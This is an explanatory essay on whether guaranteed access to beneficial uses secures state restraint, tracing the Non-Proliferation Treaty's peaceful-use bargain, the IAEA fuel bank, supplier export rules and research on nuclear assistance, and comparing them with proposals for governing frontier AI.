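# Guaranteed access to beneficial uses as a condition for restraint in AI and nuclear nonproliferation

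## What is exchanged when a state accepts limits in return for access?

An access guarantee is a promise, backed by some means of ensuring it is kept, that a state which accepts limits on a dangerous technology will still receive that technology's beneficial uses. The best-known case comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons and, in Article IV, commits members to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology. Many scholars read these provisions as a trade, called the peaceful-use bargain. Several writers on AI policy now propose a similar trade for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes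 combining domestic regulation and shared benefits with restrictions on supplies to states that do not join.

These proposals rest on the claim that states will not hold back from a dangerous technology unless someone guarantees them access to its benefits. Restraint means deciding not to develop or acquire a technology that the state could pursue, so a country with no prospect of building a bomb does not show restraint by lacking one.

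### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

The claim comes in three strengths, and different evidence counts against each.

On the necessity version, states will not accept limits without assured access. Stafford and Trager (2022) come close to this view in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper that models technology races. They conclude from the NPT that such trades "can be necessary" to make states give up a powerful technology. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on little more than a ban on spreading weapons. States without weapons, several of them close to being able to build one, then objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots and wanted something in return. But one treaty can show only that some states demanded something in return, not that all states always will, and a single capable state that held back with no assurance would refute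 the general rule. Stafford and Trager also note that the states that joined got security guarantees, so it is hard to know which benefit persuaded them. They report an objection from the historian Swango that Washington was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. If states could get that help without joining, it gave them little reason to join.

The sufficiency version holds that assured access is enough on its own to secure restraint. Few people defend this outright, but a plan that offers access without inspections or penalties depends on it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, give a reason to doubt it. They expect China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want the United States to be ready to threaten China's trade. If they are right, generous access to American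 models would not secure Chinese restraint, because China would be giving up its position relative to the United States. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, is a loose precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

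The most modest version of the claim is that access makes restraint more likely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources could encourage states that are not at the frontier to join an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that such agreements have used shared benefits to encourage participation. A single counterexample would not disprove this version. Testing it requires comparing states that had access with similar states that did not, which is difficult because suppliers choose whom to help and governments that want nuclear weapons have an added reason to seek reactors. Access could also make restraint less likely if civilian help makes weapons easier to build.

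All three versions assume that access can be exchanged for limits only if the recipient could not get it otherwise. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that deliberate sharing may prove redundant if markets spread AI's benefits anyway. Stafford and Trager point out that a supplier who stops a technology from spreading freely preserves the value of sharing it in a deal. A bargain over access therefore usually requires restricting access outside the bargain. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does this explicitly, since states outside it would lose access to the most advanced AI chips. Whether a government sees such an arrangement as an offer or a threat will depend a good deal on what it could buy before the agreement.

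### A right, a promise and a guarantee

"Access" can mean three different commitments. A legal right to use a technology obliges others not to forbid it, but a state with the right to run reactors may still have no fuel, no engineers and no willing seller. A promise to help commits a supplier to provide something, though the supplier may later change its mind or find that the recipient no longer qualifies. Article IV of the NPT contains a right and a promise of help. A guarantee also specifies what happens if the supplier fails to deliver.

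One example of guaranteed access is the fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects it. The bank holds low-enriched uranium, which manufacturers make into reactor fuel. IAEA slides on assurance of supply set out a possible framework with three levels, starting with the ordinary market, then backup commitments from enrichment companies and governments, and finally a reserve of uranium. A state can turn to the bank only when its supply has broken down and it cannot buy fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have a safeguards agreement in force, comply with it, and pay the full cost of restocking, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). The IAEA's board and member states stressed that such assurances supplement the rights in Article IV, so a state does not give up those rights by using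 the bank.

Even the bank's guarantee covers only disruptions unrelated to technical or commercial problems, as the Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out while the plan was still under discussion. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request qualifies, and NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, observes that a state the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard him as neutral. A backup therefore shifts the problem of trust from the supplier to whoever controls the reserve, which may be an improvement but doesn't remove the problem.

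### Refusing, leaving, cheating and hedging

A regime of limits can lose a state in several ways, and an access guarantee helps more with some than with others.

A government may refuse to join an agreement because the terms look unfair or because it gets too little for what it gives up. It may join and later leave because its security worsens or the benefits no longer seem worth the limits. It may also stay in and cheat, keeping the benefits while secretly pursuing the limited technology. Defection means actually pursuing that technology, whether as a member or as a non-party (a state that has not joined or has left), so a non-party that does not pursue it has not defected.

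Some cases fall between leaving an agreement and staying in it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, describes what happened to the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The two governments renewed it for five years shortly before it expired. Russia then suspended its participation in 2023, alleging that the United States was not complying. The allegation also shows that each side can accuse the other of having defected first.

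A state hedges when it builds its own capability as insurance against losing supply, without breaking any commitment. The United States is doing this now. Russia supplies about 44 percent of the world's uranium enrichment services, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), and the US Department of Energy is putting $3.4 billion into domestic production, partly to end reliance on Russian fuel. This raises no suspicion of a bomb programme because the United States already has nuclear weapons. When a state without weapons builds an enrichment plant for the same reason, its neighbours cannot tell whether the plant is insurance or the first stage of a weapons programme, and the government itself may not have decided.

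These motives call for different remedies. Better terms may bring in a state that refuses, inspection may catch one that cheats, and the prospect of losing something valuable may keep in one that is thinking of leaving. Backup supply most directly helps the hedger, which fears a supply cutoff, meaning a supplier's refusal or suspension of something the state relies on. HuffPost's *IAEA Bank of Low-Enriched Uranium Launches*, an opinion piece in favour of the bank, says that a country's choice between importing fuel and enriching its own may depend on whether an assured supply mechanism exists. But the bank does not address the motive of a government that wants a weapon for its own sake.

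### How reactor fuel relates to bomb material

Mined uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons material is usually about 90 percent.

The common method of enriching uranium uses gas centrifuges. Operators convert the uranium into a gas and feed it into cylinders that spin very fast. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, and operators draw off the remaining gas, which is richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect many of them in chains called cascades and pass the gas along until it reaches the enrichment level they want.

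The same process can enrich uranium beyond 5 percent. If a plant started with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and lost none of those 7, it would have to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4 percent uranium-235, but only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some uranium-235, and the work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but reaching 4 percent still takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021), enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

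Sources differ somewhat on how far the same enrichment plants can serve for both reactor fuel and weapons uranium. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, says in *Uranium Enrichment* that weapons uranium needs plants specially designed for it. IEER (2004), an American research institute, says that the same process and facilities can make both, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that a country can reconfigure its centrifuges into cascades for either purpose. These positions are fairly close, because the arrangement of a cascade matters but a state that has mastered centrifuges can rearrange them.

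Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. A working reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, and reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel. The separated plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or in a bomb, and the IAEA assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a first bomb. Some reactors, such as the Canadian Candu design, run on natural uranium and need no enrichment, but their spent fuel also contains plutonium.

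Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a state is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's declared stocks with what they find, and they watch enrichment and reprocessing plants most closely, in some cases with monitors that report enrichment levels directly to the agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for AI, notes that each state settles the details with the IAEA and proposes to copy this method. Safeguards give warning of diversion but don't physically prevent it, and a state can keep a clean record until it expels the inspectors.

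### Who controls access to AI

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialised processors, or chips, installed in data centres. The chips run vast amounts of data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. They can also train it further, which may include removing its safety measures.

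Control over AI differs by stage of development. Governments can restrict chips at the border, as the United States does with advanced chips and the inputs for making them. Hatz finds that researchers often compare chips with fissile material for this reason. Private companies, however, do most of the frontier training. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. A government that promises another state access to frontier AI is therefore promising technology that companies own.

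With hosted access, customers use the model over a network while the supplier keeps the weights. The supplier can refuse particular requests or end the service, and its government can force it to do either. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and the company disabled both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A country can't stockpile hosted access as it can reactor fuel, so it has no reserve to use during an interruption.

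In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies afterward. This is the most secure form of access for the recipient, but also the one that everybody else can control least. AI benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains across borders, can also involve providing computing power, training for specialists and money.

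### Fuel is a separable product

A supplier can export reactor fuel without exporting the enrichment plant, so the customer gets the useful product without the dangerous capability. The customer can generate electricity, but to make a bomb from that fuel it would still need centrifuges or a reprocessing plant, and inspectors know to look for both. The separation isn't perfect, because enriching uranium to the 3 to 5 percent used in reactor fuel is already much of the work of reaching weapons grade.

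The beneficial and harmful uses of a general AI model cannot be separated this way. The knowledge of biology that helps a hospital may help someone design a pathogen, and a model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model* summarises in Romanian, contrasts the fairly well-bounded uses of nuclear technology with AI's spread from medicine to military operations. It adds that officials can count bomb material, while models can be copied. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the same magazine for the point that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a general capability.

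Hatz does not think such differences make the comparison worthless, and finding out why a nuclear arrangement fails to carry over is itself useful. Stafford and Trager assume in their model that a leader can share "basic" AI while the other side gives up "transformative" AI, as a supplier shares reactor technology with a state that gives up nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment percentage, but for a general-purpose AI model, the line between what the supplier shares and what the recipient forgoes may have to separate different uses of the same system.

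## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise states that gave up nuclear weapons?

American officials first tried to separate the useful part of nuclear technology from the dangerous part in 1946, more than twenty years before the NPT. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the reasoning. Their report sorted nuclear activities by how far each would take a country towards a bomb. It classed uranium mining, enrichment and large-scale plutonium production as dangerous, and medical isotopes, small research reactors and some power reactors as safe.

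The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, in every country, and license governments and companies to carry out the safe ones. It argued that inspection alone would not work, because inspectors would have to look for bad intentions inside plants that governments were allowed to run. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government tempted to seize those on its soil would know that its rivals could do the same. The authority, which no single government would control, would also supply fuel for the safe reactors. States have never agreed to an access guarantee as strong as this one. The plan relied partly on the hope that producers could "denature" reactor material by mixing in other isotopes until it was useless for bombs. Dilution protects uranium reasonably well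 but does little for plutonium.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American proposals and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. Without Soviet consent, the plan failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support when the danger is great enough, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Shared benefits were on offer throughout the talks, but they did not settle the dispute over who would hold bombs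 until the controls were working.

### Atoms for Peace

While Baruch's proposal was under discussion, Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, its wartime partner. Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and by then several other countries had their own reactor programmes.

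President Eisenhower changed US policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. He hoped the contributions would reduce the stocks available for weapons. He did not ask the countries receiving help to renounce nuclear weapons in general. Congress changed the law in 1954 so that the United States could supply reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements, in which the buyer promised not to use those items for military purposes.

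The Statute of the IAEA, which governments approved in 1956, works the same way. The agency's job is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The restriction covers only that assistance, so a government could import a reactor, accept inspectors there and work on a bomb at another site with its own uranium without breaking any promise to the agency. The agency also did not become the major distributor of fuel that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly.

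For about fifteen years before the NPT, governments could get civilian nuclear help without giving up the option of building a bomb. This weakened what the treaty's sponsors could later offer, because countries with a reactor and a willing supplier already had much of what Article IV would promise, and the risk for them was losing it.

### Who asked for the peaceful-use clauses

The treaty began as an attempt by the superpowers to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft in 1965, both mainly about the transfer of weapons. That November the General Assembly asked for a broader treaty with an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. But the superpowers spent the next year on their own differences, chiefly over nuclear arrangements within NATO. By the end of 1966, as Stafford and Trager recount,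 they had agreed on the central prohibition.

The objections that followed came from both American allies and non-aligned states, which had joined neither Cold War bloc. West Germany, Japan and Italy had advanced industries and worried that international inspectors would steal their commercial secrets, while companies in the nuclear-armed states would face no inspection. India and Brazil wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which some governments then seriously considered for digging canals and harbours. Some objectors had leverage. Stafford and Trager point out that a 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged several of them capable of making nuclear weapons within ten years.

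The peaceful-use clauses entered the draft in stages. In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical texts that recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to exchange information about it, but did not require anyone to help. Mexico proposed a duty to help in September, and the revised draft of January 1968 included a softer version. In the last round of changes, at the end of May, the superpowers extended the exchange to cover "equipment, materials" as well as information, and added a reference to the needs of developing areas. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained and has never signed.

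This sequence supports the view that states without nuclear weapons secured the clauses as a condition of joining. It also shows how little the sponsors had to commit to, since each revision added a benefit to the text without saying who would provide it.

### The treaty's articles by function

Articles I and II contain the prohibition. In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. In Article II, all other parties agree not to receive or make them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a state that first did so later cannot qualify.

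Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produced themselves. This went well beyond the IAEA Statute, under which inspections had covered particular items. Suppliers also agree to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. In return for accepting inspection, members are promised that inspectors will "avoid hampering" their economic and technological development, which addressed West German and Japanese fears.

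The treaty's promised benefits are in Articles IV and V. The first paragraph of Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. In the second paragraph, members "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications, especially in the territories of non-nuclear members. Article V promised non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the nuclear-weapon states would carry out for them.

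Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The same article gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Until then, states that felt they had received too little could hope to use the coming renewal decision to get more. Afterwards they could still complain or leave, but they no longer had a renewal decision to use as leverage.

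### What Article IV leaves open

Article IV does not specify how much fuel or equipment a member is owed, at what price, or from which supplier. The phrases "fullest possible" and "in a position to do so" leave each supplier to judge its own capacity. A supplier can also refuse a customer by citing Article I, which forbids it to assist a weapons programme "in any way". If the refusal is unreasonable, the customer can protest at the review conferences that members hold every five years, but the treaty provides no court, compensation or substitute supply.

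The treaty was more exact about peaceful nuclear explosions. Under Article V, the charge for the explosive devices was to be "as low as possible" and to exclude the cost of research and development. This is the only benefit in the treaty with a rule about price, and no state ever received it. Peaceful explosions proved impractical, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 would prohibit them. Governments really wanted reactors and fuel, and the treaty left suppliers free to decide the terms for those.

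There were practical reasons to keep the promise vague. In 1968 nobody knew which countries would want reactors, or what kind, and a fixed entitlement would have obliged suppliers to help governments they had begun to suspect. But the treaty gave a government deciding whether to rely on imported fuel little more than a general expectation that someone would sell it. Such a promise may persuade a government to sign but not convince it that hedging is unnecessary.

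### Does the right cover enrichment and reprocessing?

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Suppliers and many non-aligned states have drawn opposite conclusions from this silence.

Britain clearly stated the supplier reading at the 2026 Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), its representative told the committee on peaceful uses that the treaty confers no "standalone right" to either process. She argued that members hold their Article IV right in conformity with Articles I and II, so they cannot treat it as an automatic entitlement to sensitive technology. In her view, this only reflects the treaty's balance of rights and duties and does not narrow Article IV.

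Non-aligned states usually answer that Article IV covers "production and use" of nuclear energy without listing exceptions, and that producing fuel is part of producing energy. Article II forbids making a weapon, and enriching uranium to 4 percent under inspection does not make one. They can also point out that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium as members without nuclear weapons, and other members do not treat them as violators. Allowing some members this technology while denying it to others looks to many governments like the discrimination that Article IV rules out.

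The early American record supports the non-aligned side. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in July 1968 that uranium enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. In 2010 all the treaty's members, including Britain and the United States, agreed in a final document that they should respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle.

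Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the freedom to build an enrichment plant with a right to be sold one. Britain's denial of an "automatic entitlement" is most persuasive against the claimed right to be sold a plant, while the non-aligned arguments are strongest in defence of the freedom to build. Going by the treaty's text and history, an inspected member in good standing may enrich uranium, and a supplier may decline to help it. Suppliers worry that a country could master enrichment legally and then leave the treaty under Article X, and states without the technology object that a freedom they can't exercise without help has little value. Because the freedom is tied to Articles I and II, governments can also argue that a particular state has forfeited it through its conduct, as several Western governments have done with Iran.

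In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting governments, wrote the suppliers' view into its export rules by adopting specific criteria for transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Among other things, a recipient must belong to the NPT and fully comply with its safeguards agreement. Many states without the technology see such rules as a second treaty that they had no part in negotiating.

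### Was it a bargain at all?

Reading the NPT as a trade assumes that each side gave something because it got something. Swango disputed this in a 2014 article. He pointed to American help for countries outside the treaty, and argued that the United States did not commit itself to assisting the countries that renounced weapons when it accepted the treaty. If he is right, it is hard to describe the assistance as something countries received in return for joining.

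Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, the promise of civilian cooperation was essential to persuading states to join the treaty and forgo nuclear weapons. Swango's account supports this point. He reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies refused to join a discriminatory system "unless they received something in exchange for adhering."

Both accounts can be true. Swango describes what the United States thought it owed, and Stafford and Trager describe what other governments said they required. The other governments' demands matter more for judging whether access is necessary to secure restraint, because those governments were the ones being asked to hold back. But governments have good reason to exaggerate their demands in a negotiation, and no one tested whether these would have signed a treaty without Article IV. The record shows that they asked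 for the clauses and that the sponsors thought it wise to agree. It is much less certain that West Germany or Japan would have stayed out otherwise, given how much both depended on American protection.

It is also unclear which promise persuaded states to give up nuclear weapons. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, describes the core bargain of 1968 as restraint in exchange for disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states, and does not include peaceful uses in it. Rauf is a former head of verification policy at the IAEA and a sharp critic of the nuclear powers. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* ties both disarmament and peaceful-use rights to the commitments of non-nuclear states. It also describes a motive that requires nothing from the nuclear powers, since states without weapons gain security from one another's restraint. The United States has recently favoured a narrower reading. According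 to Rauf, its delegation closed the 2026 conference by saying that the NPT is a non-proliferation treaty and "not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

Disarmament may have been the main thing the nuclear powers promised in return for other states' restraint. They have not fully delivered it, yet nearly all the other members have remained in the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Rauf recalls that a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons was also essential to winning Arab consent to the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. He finds that none of the resolution's requirements has been met, yet no Arab state has left. Members may stay because other benefits are enough, because leaving would hurt them, or because they never wanted a bomb. Any of these explanations is a problem for the claim that restraint collapses when the promised return fails to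 arrive.

The treaty's offer of civilian technology in exchange for restraint seems to have become a stronger incentive some years after the signing. Stafford and Trager cite a 2020 study by Gibbons, who finds that most major suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments from their customers after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and that the prospect of civilian technology then persuaded some states to join the NPT.

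### Supply to states outside the treaty

For the treaty's first two decades, non-parties could still buy civilian nuclear technology on fairly easy terms. Article III required safeguards on nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, but most suppliers took this to cover only the exported items and the material made with them. A non-party could therefore buy a reactor, open it to inspectors and keep the rest of its programme closed, while a member buying the same reactor had to open its whole programme.

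India's 1974 nuclear test showed how little a promise of peaceful use could guarantee. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water supplied by the United States, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India said it had kept this promise and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions of sale. Its guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export law.

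At first the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed sales under item-by-item safeguards, which cover only particular facilities and materials. In 1992 it began requiring full-scope safeguards, meaning that a non-nuclear state must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities before it can buy reactors, fuel or other specialised items under a new contract. The NPT's members endorsed this principle in 1995 and added that buyers should have made a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. These conditions largely shut India, Pakistan and Israel out of the regular nuclear market, apart from older contracts and some help with safety.

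The rule did not bring any of those three into the treaty. India tested weapons again in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Governments that had decided they needed a bomb, or at least the option to build one, were willing to lose civilian trade.

In September 2008 the Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule, after three years of diplomacy led by the United States. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under permanent safeguards. The civilian facilities included 14 of the 22 power reactors then operating or under construction. India also reaffirmed its moratorium on testing and promised not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. It kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors to inspectors.

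Critics complained that the exemption rewarded India for staying out of the treaty. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up their nuclear ambitions, or bombs in South Africa's case, and accepted inspection of everything in order to trade freely. India now had nearly the same access while keeping its arsenal. Imported fuel could also free India's scarce domestic uranium for military use. Pakistan soon asked why it should not receive the same treatment.

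The deal's defenders answered that India had broken no NPT obligation because it had never accepted one. They said that under the treaty's definition India could join only by disarming, which no Indian government would do, and that thirty years of exclusion had not changed this. They also argued that inspecting fourteen reactors was better than inspecting a handful, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had a good record of not passing its technology on. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, supported the agreement on such grounds.

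The defence is strong as an argument about India but weaker as one about the regime, since every member can now see that a large enough country may obtain supply on special terms if it waits. No member has yet left the NPT to follow India's path, which suggests that the immediate damage was smaller than critics feared. But this is weak evidence, because few members could expect Washington to court them as it courted India.

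### The 2026 Review Conference

The members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time in a row they adopted no substantive document. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran in February 2026. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) notes that Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, while insisting that its programme was civilian. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), citing diplomats who were present, reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier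 passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the members. An attempt to save the part on improving the review process also failed, which Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes to Russia, China and Iran. It adds that other disputes might have blocked the document even if Iran had not.

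The review conference did not fail over peaceful uses. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft still had a section on them, and the heaviest cuts were to disarmament. The draft also kept general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, though it did not name the attacks on Iran. Because the members did not adopt the draft, their most recent agreed wording on Article IV is still that of 2010.

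In the committee debate, states disagreed over an early draft that called for eliminating "undue constraints" on access to nuclear technology. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada objected that export controls were not undue constraints and made peaceful trade possible, and Norway said they build trust. China sided with developing countries that wanted "excessive and unreasonable restrictions" removed. Cameroon went furthest in trying to repair the article's omissions. It proposed that any state restricting the right to peaceful use should have to justify the measure under the treaty and submit it to periodic review by the members. It also asked for assured funding for the IAEA's technical cooperation, free of conditions unrelated to safeguards, and for transparent guidelines on the transfer of small modular reactors, a newer type that manufacturers plan to build in factories.

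Cameroon's amendments would have made Article IV's promise more like a guarantee, although they named no supplier of last resort. They lapsed with the rest of the document. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) still listed peaceful uses among the subjects that divide the treaty's members, in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The members will hold their next review in 2031.

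## Did civilian nuclear help keep states from seeking weapons?

The treaty's text shows what governments asked for and what suppliers would promise, but not whether civilian help changed any government's decision about a bomb. Political scientists have mostly studied that question by comparing many countries over several decades. Their early results weakened the case for the peaceful-use bargain, because countries that received more nuclear help seemed more likely to seek weapons. Later work suggests that the kind of help matters a great deal and that some kinds may have discouraged states from seeking weapons.

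In most of these studies, researchers record for each country in each year what help it had received and whether it then began to pursue nuclear weapons or acquired them. Pursuit means serious steps towards a bomb, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology with no other use. A government that pursues a bomb has abandoned restraint even if it never builds one, so findings about pursuit are more relevant to the bargain than findings about acquisition.

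### Help that made weapons more likely

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, in which one government promises another technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He concluded that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors raised the risk, and he denied that any "proliferation-proof" assistance exists. He argued that a country with trained engineers and a working reactor can build a bomb sooner and more cheaply, so a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing may now be enough to justify a weapons programme.

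Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower category, sensitive help. He defined this as supplying weapons-grade material, helping to design or build a bomb, or helping with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make bomb material. Power reactors, fuel services and scientific exchanges did not count. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, and his main outcome is whether a state acquired the bomb. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, he found that a state that had received sensitive help was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb at any given time as one that had not (a 711 percent increase).

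That figure depends on very few cases. Twelve countries received sensitive help, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had acquired weapons by 2000. The result held when Kroenig removed any one of the three from his data, but not when he removed any two.

The three cases also provide little evidence about the peaceful-use bargain, because the suppliers were not offering help in exchange for restraint. The Soviet Union provided parts for China's enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly to strengthen China against a possible American attack. France gave Israel a reprocessing plant and a weapon design, and China later gave Pakistan a weapon design and enriched uranium. Kroenig's main finding is therefore best read as a warning about what to exclude from an access guarantee.

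In a footnote, he reports a more direct test of the bargain, based on whether a country had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor. Countries with that help were less likely to acquire weapons in every model he ran, though the difference was statistically significant in only some. He suggests that the NPT's exchange of reactors for restraint "may be paying off".

Kroenig and Fuhrmann reached opposite results on ordinary reactors. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), published in the journal *International Security*, contains responses to Fuhrmann's article from four scholars, including Kroenig, and Fuhrmann's reply. Differences in how the two measured nuclear help could explain some of the gap. A cooperation agreement may lead to a large reactor project, a few visits by scientists or nothing at all, whereas Kroenig's footnote concerns actual help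 with building a reactor.

Governments can also get nuclear help without finding a friendly supplier, through the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, point out that earlier studies had ignored this programme, although it is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states receiving its aid on the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use, were more likely to seek weapons. This result is a reason to be careful about fuel-cycle aid, but much of the programme concerns medicine, farming and water.

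### Reactors compared with agreements

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked more specifically whether producing nuclear electricity leads to weapons. He counted a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. Twenty-eight countries with such programmes did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys. The table gives his main comparisons between countries with and without a programme.

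| Miller's comparison | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting to pursue weapons in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the state faced US sanctions, 1945–2000 | 8.9% | 29% |

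The higher rate of pursuit among countries with energy programmes is only weak support for Fuhrmann, because it comes from about four programme starts in 780 country-years. One of the four is Iran, where work on the power reactor had stopped when the weapons programme began. After Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme raised the odds of pursuit by 40 percent, a statistically insignificant effect, while industrial capacity raised them about sevenfold. In seven of his nine models, the estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative.

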